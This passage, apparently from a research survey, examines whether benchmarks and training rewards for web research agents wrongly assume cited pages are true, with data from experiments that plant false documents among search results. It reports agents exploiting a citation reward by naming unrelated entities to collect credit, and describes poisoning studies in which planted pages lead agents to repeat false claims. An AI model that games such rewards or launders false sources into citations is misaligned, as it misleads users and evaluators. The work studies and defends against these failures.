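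### Support as a training reward

The assumption matters more when developers use support as a training reward, because the agent then learns to do whatever the check rewards. An agent could get a higher reward by citing pages that make claims without qualification. For example, a supplement seller may write that a pill cures insomnia, while a medical review describes a small and uncertain benefit in some patients. The agent can get full credit for citing either page, but the seller's sentence is easier to match. This is a prediction from the form of the reward, not an experimental result.

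Rewarding agents only for correct answers doesn't seem to fix their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None followed the planted words detectably less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on one set of questions. However, the test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and the agents had to work from fixed passages although they had been trained to search. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising an agent during training whenever its citation follows planted words. That might teach agents to cite the pages they used, but those pages could still be wrong.

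Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward citation support directly. They train agents on questions with a known answer that takes several steps to find. A language model first splits each question into single facts. A fact earns credit if the agent names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. Let *o* be 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Let *c* be the share of facts that earn credit, divided by the best share among several attempts at the same question. The reward is:

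$$
R = 0.7\,o + 0.3\,o\,c
$$

A correct answer with half the citation credit of the best attempt scores 0.85, while a wrong answer scores 0 no matter how well its cited pages support it.

That last condition turned out to be essential. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a model with 4 billion parameters on four tests with known answers:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
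|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Citation reward for correct answers only | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Citation reward for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

When Zhang and colleagues gave the citation reward to wrong answers too, the model did worse on all four tests than it had before reinforcement learning. Their training method compares several attempts at a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, the wrong answer with the best citations scores highest, so the model learns to produce more answers like it.

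Agents also exploited the citation reward. When facts did not have to connect to the final answer, agents learned to name things that fitted a single fact but were unrelated to the question. The researchers count at most 20 cited URLs per answer so that an agent can't raise its reward by citing a huge number of pages.

The answer key guards against errors only in the final answer. The people and things an agent names in intermediate steps don't have to match the ones the question's makers had in mind, so the agent can still earn credit for a step based on a mistaken page. Open-ended research tasks usually have no answer key, so they lack the safeguard that made the citation reward work.

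*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for such open-ended reports. Half of the reward depends on what the report covers, a fifth on its citations, a fifth on its format and a tenth on the model's use of search. These parts are added, so a report can earn the citation reward even if its content is poor. Xie and colleagues' QUEST reward, by contrast, multiplies the citation score by the content score.

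Two parts of this reward rely on the truthful-source assumption. The citation part rewards claims that the cited text supports. The content part uses criteria that a language model wrote from retrieved documents, so a report may have to repeat a document's mistake to meet them. During training, the agent searched only Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, where the assumption is more reasonable than on the open web. Zhu and colleagues then tested the agent with live web search, although its training environment had not required it to tell reliable websites from unreliable ones.

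*Mind2Web 2* warns that training on its judges could amplify biases in the evaluation method. The truthful-source assumption is a plausible example of such a bias.

No one appears to have measured whether such rewards lead agents to worse sources. Zhang and colleagues report that their larger model cited 4.3 pages per answer after training with the citation reward, compared with 3.5 after training on correct answers alone, but they didn't rate the pages. A direct test would be to ask an agent the same questions before and after training, then have people judge the cited pages without knowing which version cited them.

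## Why benchmarks leave the truth of web pages unchecked

*Mind2Web 2* puts the truth of cited pages outside its scope without giving a reason. In earlier work on attribution, Rashkin and colleagues left truth out because they wanted to measure support separately from source quality. Bohnet and colleagues left it out because they thought that truth was too hard to judge and that readers could decide which sources to trust. The other defences below don't appear in these three works, but a benchmark's designers could reasonably offer them.

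### Measuring one thing at a time

In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether the source document was "correct or trustworthy". The researchers said this was clearly important but belonged in a separate task. Annotators also had to ignore relevance. When a user asked which era the British Invasion in music happened in, one system replied with a list of bands. The annotators marked the reply as attributable because the document named those bands, even though the reply didn't give the era.

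There is a good case for judging whether a page supports a claim separately from whether the page is reliable. If one verdict covers both, a developer who sees a failure can't tell whether the agent misread a good page or trusted a bad one, and those faults need different fixes.

But if support and source quality are to be measured separately, someone still has to measure source quality. Rashkin and colleagues themselves described checking a text against a known source as necessary but not sufficient. *Mind2Web 2* checks whether cited pages support claims but doesn't measure the quality of those pages, and it still counts supported claims towards completing the task. The argument for separate measurement requires two scores, so it can't justify using the support score for both purposes.

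### Truth is harder to judge than support

Bohnet and colleagues see attribution as having the advantage of avoiding judgements of factuality, which they consider difficult for all but the simplest questions. If a system gave only an answer, raters would have to search for evidence themselves. The paper warns that this would be a heavy, perhaps impossible, burden.

Even judging whether a page supports a claim is difficult. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators to do it. On one set of conversational answers, pairs of annotators agreed about support 89% of the time, but the annotators agreed with two experts on only 78% of judgements in a small sample. The annotators could also skip documents that required specialist knowledge, such as a table of the chemical reactions in the Krebs cycle. An annotator who can't tell whether a biochemistry page supports a claim is unlikely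 to know whether the page is correct.

A poor truth check can even make a benchmark less accurate. Let *q* be the share of supported claims that are false, *c* the share of those false claims that the truth check catches, and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. An evaluator who accepts every supported claim is wrong about a share *q* of them. With the truth check, the share of wrong verdicts becomes *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*w*, which is an improvement only if:

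$$
w < \frac{qc}{1-q}
$$

Suppose 5% of supported claims are false and the truth check catches 80% of them. Among 1,000 claims, an evaluator who assumes that every page is true makes 50 mistakes. The truth check misses 10 false claims, and if it also rejects 5% of the true ones, or about 48, it makes 58 mistakes. It is worth using only if it wrongly rejects fewer than 4.2% of the true claims.

If 20% of the claims were false, the same check would reduce mistakes from 200 to 80. The difficulty argument is therefore strong only when false pages are rare, and an evaluator who never checks any pages doesn't know whether they are.

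The argument that truth is hard to check is also stronger for a benchmark of long reports on medicine or economics than for *Mind2Web 2*, where many leaves concern simple claims, such as a price, a date or a name.

### The regress of sources

To check a page about an earthquake's death toll, an evaluator needs another page, which may also be wrong and need checking against a third, and so on. This defence of leaving pages unchecked is a reconstruction, but a natural one, because an evaluator who distrusts one page seems to have no reason to trust the next.

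However, a support check also stops at the first page, which the agent chose. Checking a second page can help a lot. Suppose two pages each have a 10% chance of giving a wrong death toll. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. If the second page's figure came from the first, the chance stays at 10%. It is hard to find out whether two pages are independent, because websites often reuse each other's content without attribution.

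Some claims need little checking against other pages. For example, a shop's product page nearly settles the listed price. For a small part of its criteria, *Mind2Web 2* uses a script to get the correct answer from a fixed page that the task's writers chose in advance. The evaluation still depends on a web page being true, but the agent didn't choose that page.

So the regress rules out certainty, which no benchmark needs. An evaluator can still prefer a better stopping point to a worse one.

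### Facts that change and questions without an agreed answer

Rashkin and colleagues compare disagreements among their annotators to those among journalists, researchers and judges, who often disagree legitimately. Bohnet and colleagues give differing opinions as one reason answers are hard to evaluate. Neither group argues from this that evaluators should leave web pages unchecked, so that step is also a reconstruction.

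Changing facts are mainly a practical problem. An evaluator can ask whether a wardrobe cost $220 on the day the agent answered, but a month later there may be no public record of that price, so the evaluator has to check promptly.

Disputed questions are harder to check. No evaluator can write a one-word answer key for whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change, but an evaluator can check the figures an answer uses and whether it mentions the disagreement. If the pages are left unchecked, an answer that cites only one side can earn full credit. Disputes are a good reason to add a verdict of "disputed" rather than accept whatever the cited page says.

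This defence does little for *Mind2Web 2* in any case, since the benchmark excludes vague and highly subjective questions.

### What a second investigation would cost

Cost is the most practical defence. Bohnet and colleagues mention the burden on human raters, but the estimate here is a reconstruction from published figures. For *Mind2Web 2*, multiplying the test tasks by the average number of leaves, the runs and the systems gives:

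$$
120 \times 34 \times 3 \times 10 = 122{,}400 \text{ leaf checks}
$$

The real number is lower, because the software normally skips the remaining checks once a critical one fails, and because some leaves don't involve a web page. Still, 122,400 is a reasonable upper figure for the number of claims someone would have to investigate.

The experienced annotators in the study by Rashkin and colleagues took 73 seconds on average to check a conversational answer against a document they already had. Finding out whether a claim is true would take longer, since the investigator has to look for evidence and compare sources. The figures in the table, ten minutes for a person or five additional pages for a program, are guesses. Checking a price might take one minute, while checking a drug's effect might take several days.

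| Work | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People check support for every leaf | 73 seconds each | About 2,500 hours |
| People investigate the truth of every leaf | 10 minutes each | 20,400 hours |
| A program investigates the truth of every leaf | 5 more pages each | 612,000 page readings |
| People investigate a sample of 400 claims per system | 10 minutes each | About 670 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the full human investigation would take one person about ten years. A program would be much cheaper, and some evaluators use language models to search for outside evidence. But such a search has no natural end, so the evaluator has to set a limit and accept that some claims will stay undecided.

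The last row weakens the argument considerably. If 90% of a system's claims are true, a random sample of 400 will usually estimate that share to within about three percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Checking the sample would take less time than building *Mind2Web 2*, which required at least 1,000 hours of human work. Investigators could also reuse their findings, since 30 answers to the same task will often contain the same facts.

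Cost is therefore a convincing reason not to investigate every claim. It is much less convincing as a reason to investigate none.

### How task selection limits the damage

*Mind2Web 2* reduces its dependence on truthful pages by choosing suitable tasks. People proposed tasks based on their own search needs and supplied draft answers or useful links. Other team members then removed vague or subjective words such as "good" and "effective". At least two more people then completed each task to look for ambiguities and anything that would break the assumptions behind link-based evaluation.

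Using objective questions probably helps quite a bit, because questions about products, prizes or people often have an official page that nearly settles the answer. The validators had to find such pages, so they had a chance to notice if sources contradicted each other. The judge also doesn't have to weigh several sources against one another, because one page must be enough for each check.

But nothing in the selection process stops an agent from citing a careless blog when an official page is available.

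Besides subjective questions, the selection rules exclude tasks that involve non-English websites, video, complex reasoning such as summarising a difficult research paper, or evidence that can't be split into single-page checks. The researchers don't think these exclusions significantly reduce the benchmark's usefulness. But they criticise BrowseComp for departing from what users really ask by requiring short, fixed answers, and their own rules have the same problem to a lesser degree.

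*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what people ask, based on queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. A language model labelled a sample of the queries, and each query could get more than one label. In Asta's question-answering tool, about 13% of queries asked for a specific fact, 19% asked about causes or relationships, and 52% explored a broad topic.

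Asta is for scientific literature, so people probably ask general search agents for simple facts more often than they ask Asta. Even so, assuming that cited pages are true is riskier for questions about causes than for the kinds of questions *Mind2Web 2* selects, so a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence about an agent's answers to the kinds it leaves out.

### Whether readers open the links

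According to Bohnet and colleagues, attribution lets a user or developer look at the source and decide how far to trust it. The evaluator then checks only that the page supports the claim and leaves the reader, who knows what is at stake, to judge the page itself, which works only if readers open the pages.

In ordinary search, people rarely open the sources that an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with links. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to those results pages.

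That figure may be slightly too low. The researchers collected the summaries in April, after the searches, and recorded at most three sources for each, so they could have missed some clicks. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking. Someone who asks for a long research report presumably has more reason to look at its sources.

Records from Asta suggest that few people follow the links to cited papers. Haddad and colleagues found that users clicked through to at least one paper in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality, and in 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. Asta also shows excerpts from the cited papers within the report, and clicks on these excerpts rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries. But the excerpts mostly help users judge whether a paper supports the report's claim, and are much less useful for judging whether the paper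 is any good.

The rates are higher in experiments, but still low. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot their own questions and could hover over a citation to see the source's address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, and the rates for hovering and clicking stayed below 25% for every system. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment with 394 people, most participants didn't click through to the original sources.

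Checking pages takes effort, which is one likely reason benchmarks don't do it. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) valued sources as evidence they could inspect, but some admitted that opening them felt like too much work.

People report clicking links more often in surveys than browsing records show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported that 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources, which is roughly four in ten of the 9% who used chatbots for news. People who clicked from a chatbot were also more likely to say they wanted to verify the news than people who clicked from search or social media. Self-reports can exaggerate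 good habits, and a person who often clicks may still skip most links, so the browsing records are better evidence of how many pages go unread.

Citations can persuade people who don't read them. Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random links from other people's questions. Relevant citations increased trust more than random ones did. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, although this may be because doubtful people check more.

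The agent may not have opened the page either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how often several agents opened the pages they cited. OpenAI's Luna opened 9 to 19% of them and Sol opened 16 to 30%, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4%. The agents may have seen the relevant text in search results, which can include passages from a page, but an excerpt gives them less information for judging whether the source is reliable.

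Suppose a reader opens 10% of the links in an answer and recognises half of the false pages among them. The reader then catches 5% of the false claims supported by false pages cited in the answer. A careful person can judge a cited page, but leaving that judgement to readers would let most false pages go unnoticed.

### Wikipedia's additional requirement

Wikipedia's verifiability policy is much like a support check. It requires that readers be able to check an article's content against published sources, and an editor can't add a fact just because they know it is true. For years the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth".

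The policy also requires the source to be reliable, which generally means that it has a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Editors usually can't cite a personal blog for facts about other people, and surprising claims need especially strong sources. If reliable sources disagree, the article should describe the disagreement and give each view appropriate weight.

If a travel blog wrongly lists a museum's admission as free, the Verifier in *Mind2Web 2* would accept the claim because the blog supports it. A Wikipedia editor could remove the same claim because the blog is a weak source, even without knowing what the museum charges.

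Wikipedia's editors thus judge sources without ruling on the truth of every claim. This gives them a workable place to stop the regress, and it saves work because they can assess a newspaper once and apply the result to thousands of citations. They keep a public list of these assessments for sources that come up often.

Under this system, editors argue about borderline sources, and a newspaper that is reliable on elections may be poor on medicine. The rule also allows reliable sources' mistakes into articles, so a benchmark that copied the system would still give credit for some false claims, though probably fewer.

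The experiments by Bohnet and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia, whose editors had already done some screening for reliability. *Mind2Web 2* tests agents on the open web and does not require the pages they cite to be reliable.

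## What agents do when a plausible page is false

If agents compared their sources and rejected the false ones, they would cite few false pages, and the truthful-source assumption would let few false claims through. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers placed false pages among the sources an agent could find to test whether it would reject them. Many agents repeated the false claim, although the rate varied widely with the model and the task.

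### One false document among true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a list of supplier codes with certificate dates and delivery records to identify the supplier, Brindle Components. A second set of records, including payment accounts and gate arrivals, leads to the same answer.

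The researchers ran every task in two conditions. In the clean condition, the agent searched these records and a large collection of background documents. In the noisy condition, they added one document. In this example, it was a short trade-magazine review that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication, as meeting both requirements. The question and the true records stayed the same. If an agent finds Brindle in the clean condition and answers Orison in the noisy one, the review is very probably the reason.

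The main measure is conditional deference. Let *C* be the tasks an agent gets right in the clean condition, and *D* the tasks on which it gives the planted false answer in the noisy condition:

$$
\text{Conditional deference}=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C|}
$$

This leaves out tasks the agent couldn't solve in the first place, and it doesn't count other wrong answers. The figures are averages of three runs:

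| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B's score fell by only seven points, but it was already low. On the few tasks the model could solve, it switched to the false answer more than half the time.

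In one run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean condition. When the false document was added, it gave the planted answer on 68 of those tasks, stayed right on 12 and made a different mistake on one. It also gave the planted answer on all 19 tasks it had failed in the clean condition. A different agent program, MiroFlow, did somewhat better with the same model, but its accuracy still fell from 70% to 22%.

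The false answer was easier to get because an agent could read it in one sentence, whereas it had to work out the true answer from several records. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy in the noisy condition rose from 12% to 63%. Even then, it gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

### Stopping too early

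GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task in the clean condition and 4.5 in the noisy one. It retrieved a complete set of records for 45 tasks in the clean condition but only 16 in the noisy one. Every noisy run still retrieved at least one true record along with the false document. The agent usually had some of the evidence but stopped searching before it had enough to notice the conflict.

In other cases, the agent had enough evidence to answer correctly but still got it wrong. In another supplier task, it found records showing that Palisade Coatings met every requirement and that its rival, Rook Machining, had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. It ran two more searches, retrieved the record of the late delivery again, and gave Rook Machining as its answer.

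The researchers describe these two failures with a simple model. Let *r* be the chance that the agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops searching. Let *δ*₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer without that evidence, and *δ*₁ the chance that it does so with it. The overall chance of a false answer is:

$$
d=(1-r)\,\delta_0+r\,\delta_1
$$

Suppose the agent needs four more searches to find the evidence and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It finds the evidence only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. If it accepts the false document whenever it stops early, it gives the false answer 59% of the time, even if it always handles contrary evidence correctly. Raising its limit from ten searches to 100 makes no difference, because it stops before reaching either limit. These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers did not estimate the stopping chance for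 real agents.

When GPT-5.4 received all the records for a task at once and did no searching, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. Since it failed only nine with the false document included, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which that document had misled it during a search.

A general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 12% to 28%. Two more specific prompts, which warned against relying on summaries that state an answer directly and told the agent to prefer the underlying records, raised it to 67% and 64%. But these prompts almost tell the agent which kind of page is false, and a user with an ordinary question seldom knows that.

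The apparent source of the false claim also mattered, but less than one might hope. Conditional deference fell from 84% when the claim came from a trade magazine to 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. With an official-looking audit report, it was 83%, about the same as with the magazine.

### False conclusions in long reports

The tasks in *DRNOISE* have short answers, whereas *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false conclusion would survive in a full research report. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a system called MisKnow-Agent prepared one false conclusion and documents that supported it. One task is to explain how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that a new version of a chemistry program has a setting that solves the problem, and that 92% of research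 groups in the field already use it. The researchers checked every false conclusion by hand against authoritative sources.

The experiment tested two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion. Mentioning it, attributing it to someone else or refuting it didn't count. The judge, a language model, agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

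Without any false documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one false document, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations of framework and model. Adding more raised the rate only slightly, to between 58% and 61% with two to five documents.

The 0% is good evidence that the documents caused the adoptions. It can't indicate how often these agents reach false conclusions in ordinary use, because the false conclusions in the documents were so specific that an agent would be very unlikely to produce one by chance.

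The researchers then varied one condition at a time, with up to three false documents per task:

| Condition | Average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Apparent authority of the source | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style of the document | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social post 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
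| First appearance in the agent's work | At the start 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

A document's rank in the search results hardly mattered, so ranking a false page low does little to protect an agent that reads a whole page of results. Looking like a scientific paper helped a document more than a prestigious name did. A careful reader might use either sign to pick a good source, but an agent that relies on them without checking further is easy to mislead.

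The timing of the false document had by far the largest effect. An agent that finds one early, rather than just before writing, still has searches left that may contradict it or push it out of the notes. Part of the difference may also be that some agents in the earlier conditions never retrieved the false documents.

Retrieval explains some differences between frameworks as well. The adoption rate is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion. For the model Intern-S1-Pro, the figures are:

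$$
\text{WebThinker: } 0.72\times 0.764\approx 0.55
\qquad\qquad
\text{DeerFlow: } 0.94\times 0.809\approx 0.76
$$

WebThinker accepted false claims less often than DeerFlow, but about 17 points of the 21-point gap arose because it retrieved the false documents less often. Once it had retrieved one, it was nearly as likely as DeerFlow to accept the claim.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. It adopted 54% of the false conclusions from sources with high apparent authority but only 8% of those from low-authority sources, a much steeper drop than in the open-source systems. With one document instead of three, the rate was 27%. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Google's search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left web search on. The system may have given these more weight than pages it found by searching, so the comparison with the other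 frameworks is rough.

### Recognising a false page and resisting it

Before the experiment, five language models with web search examined each of these documents on its own. If any of the five accepted a document's central claim as real, the researchers sent it back for rewriting, and they kept only documents that all five eventually classed as misleading. The unanimous result therefore follows from how the documents were selected and doesn't show that the models detect misleading pages perfectly.

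Suppose each of the five models recognised only 60% of false documents, and their mistakes were independent. All five would reject the same false document on the first attempt about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the researchers kept only the documents that all five rejected, they could truthfully report that every model had rejected every document in the collection, although each model misses 40% of false documents in general.

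The number of documents kept can't serve as a detection rate either, because a document could be rewritten several times before it counted. Three levels of authority, five institutions at each level and four styles give 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all, and the final collection has 5,933. The selection also doesn't measure how often the models would reject true documents, so a model that called every document misleading would have passed.

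The selection makes the agents' behaviour more striking, because the three models that ran the agents were among the five that had rejected the documents. Each model had classed a document as misleading when asked about it directly, but often based a report on the document's conclusion when the document turned up during a longer task.

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini to remove unreliable pages from search results before an agent read them. They hadn't selected the pages for being recognisable. The model detected 44.2% of the false pages, which cut the agents' unsafe answers by roughly half. A reminder in the agent's instructions that some pages might be unreliable had very little effect. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap", meaning that the model can detect some bad pages when that is its only task but still uses them when answering a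 question.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to verify important claims during the research, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | False conclusions adopted, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro it did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, so it could find the same false documents and treat them as confirmation. An evaluator who checks a claim with a fresh web search runs the same risk.

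### How much depends on the model and the test

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues tested 17 language models on 300 ordinary questions. They added one unreliable page to real search results and checked whether the agent's answer passed on the page's harmful content, such as misinformation, a biased claim or undeserved product promotion. Without the page, less than 1% of answers on average contained such content.

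With the page present, GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when it had to answer from a single search, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep research framework. GPT-5's rates were much lower, at 18.4% with a single search and 5.0% when it could choose its own searches. Misinformation was the hardest category. With a single search, GPT-5 repeated it in 35.6% of cases, about twice its overall rate.

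These rates cover only questions that Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered safely without the page and unsafely with it. This filter left 60 of the 318 candidate questions about misinformation. Dong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

Agents in the study also tended to stop searching too soon. Raising GPT-4.1-mini's search limit from three to nine made no difference when it could choose how many searches to use, and about 74% of its answers were still unsafe. When it had to use all nine, the rate fell to 37%.

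The same GPT-5 did very badly in *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), which tested agents on four small imitation webs. The webs' 15,476 generated articles described invented laws, companies and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. When one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents remained confident, and GPT-5 searched about as much as before, making 6.6 tool calls per question instead of 6.5. People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it.

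The prompt had told the agents to be sceptical and to compare several sources. That fits the other experiments, where general warnings had little effect.

Memory may help explain GPT-5's mixed record. On the real web, a model often knows enough about a topic to find a false claim suspicious, while in an invented world it has only the pages. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) found direct evidence that memory can protect an agent. They gave agents generated documents and separately controlled whether these looked trustworthy, were relevant and were correct. Even when every document was false, agents used memory to correctly answer many questions from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia. But several open-weight agents also gave confident answers based on documents with obvious signs of an unreliable source. GPT-5's two results may also differ because the experiments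 used different questions and definitions of failure.

The type of question can also change which models look robust. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading web content could get 13 models to recommend a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate of the five models in *DRNOISE* when the false document was present.

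Being very suspicious also causes errors. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, which is genuine software, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no false pages.

### Whether a support check would notice

Suppose an agent answers "Orison Fabrication" in the supplier task and cites the trade-magazine review. The review names Orison as the supplier that met both requirements, so the answer passes an accurate support check. Another agent works out the right answer, Brindle Components, and cites the delivery records. Those records don't cover the safety certificate, and no single page contains the whole answer. Under the single-page rule in *Mind2Web 2*, the right answer would fail unless the evaluation script split it into separate checks.

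A correct answer from memory could score just as badly. If every page the agent found was false, as in one condition of Rousseau and colleagues' study, none would support the answer.

In the single run described above, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 87 of 100 tasks. If it had cited the false document each time, a perfect support check would have accepted all 87. Nobody knows how often it did so, because the researchers graded only the final answers. Most of the other experiments have the same limitation:

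| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Did they score citations of the false page? |
|---|---|---|
| *DRNOISE* | The final answer matches the planted one | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | The report endorses the false conclusion | No |
| Dong and colleagues | The answer passes on the page's harmful content | No |
| Shah and Ozgur | The answer is correct, or matches a false claim | No, although agents had to list the articles they used |
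| Rousseau and colleagues | The answer is correct, wrong or withheld | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The answer recommends the promoted product or service | No |

Adoption rates can't be used to measure citation rates, because an agent might cite a false page to refute it, which would be good research. It might also adopt a false claim but cite a different page, and then a support check would probably catch the error.

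One study did look at citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines how altered text on sites where anyone can post affects research reports. According to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), its main measure is the share of final reports that cite the altered page. The survey uses the term "citation laundering" for the result, since a link that should help readers check a claim instead lends the false page credibility. Even this measure doesn't establish how many of the claims would pass a support check, which would require comparing each one with the page. (The researchers behind DREAM, another evaluation framework, tested citation metrics themselves.)

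No one has measured how often misled agents cite the page that misled them, but instructions to cite a source for every claim probably make such citations common.

A support check also gives no credit for noticing a problem. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that support alone can't establish whether sources are independent or whether an agent properly handled a conflict between them. Rousseau and colleagues reward caution directly. Their score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 − *ρ* for saying "I don't know", where *ρ* is the product of the shares of documents that look trustworthy, are relevant and are correct. If all the documents look trustworthy and are relevant but half are false, declining to answer earns 0.5.

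Ratings of general quality may not reveal the problem either. Dong and colleagues had a language model rate how helpful the answers seemed. Agents that controlled their own searches averaged 91.4 out of 100 without the unreliable page and 92.2 with it.

### From the experiments to the open web

All these experiments made a false page available, and the agent usually found it. GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document in every noisy run of *DRNOISE*. On the open web, the harm depends on how often an agent comes across such a page. If that happened for 2% of questions and the agent adopted the false claim 60% of the time, 1.2% of its answers would be affected. If it happened for 20% of questions, the figure would be 12%. Weak sources do turn up in ordinary searches, but how often depends heavily on the topic.

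The false pages also had advantages that false pages on the real web often lack. In *DRNOISE*, the truth was scattered over several records, and the agent could read only excerpts of about 500 tokens (roughly 400 words). Some business research is like this, but checking a price is much less so, because the shop's own page states the answer. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as the setting in the chemistry program. The agent was unlikely to find a real page denying the existence of something nobody had heard of, so it had to notice that no independent source confirmed it.

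Language models wrote many of the false pages, and their prose may be more uniform than that of real websites, which could make the pages easier or harder to spot. Dong and colleagues didn't ask for persuasive writing in their main test, but when they asked for it in a side test, the pages misled agents more often.

The models tested are another reason for caution. Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments between September and November 2025, Shah and Ozgur tested nothing newer than GPT-5, and Rousseau and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5 models and small open-weight ones. The other three experiments in the table above included more recent models, but not the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1-mini, but general ability was not a dependable guide. Of the three models that Zhu and colleagues used in both frameworks, Qwen3.5-397B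 adopted the fewest false conclusions but ranked second on a general index of ability.

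## Rating the credibility of cited sources

A support check treats a government health page and an anonymous blog alike if both contain the claim. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a separate grade for the source. Researchers have based such grades on the type of publisher, the text of the page, who or what wrote it, and how often its facts are right. The last of these comes closest to measuring truth but is the hardest to obtain.

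### Matching the type of source to the subject

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present CiteTrace, a dataset of citations, in *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 questions from 28 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange, covering subjects such as medicine, law, programming and cooking. They chose communities where good answers require expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answers. In March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. After discarding pages they couldn't fetch and extracts they couldn't use, they had 761,495 citations to grade.

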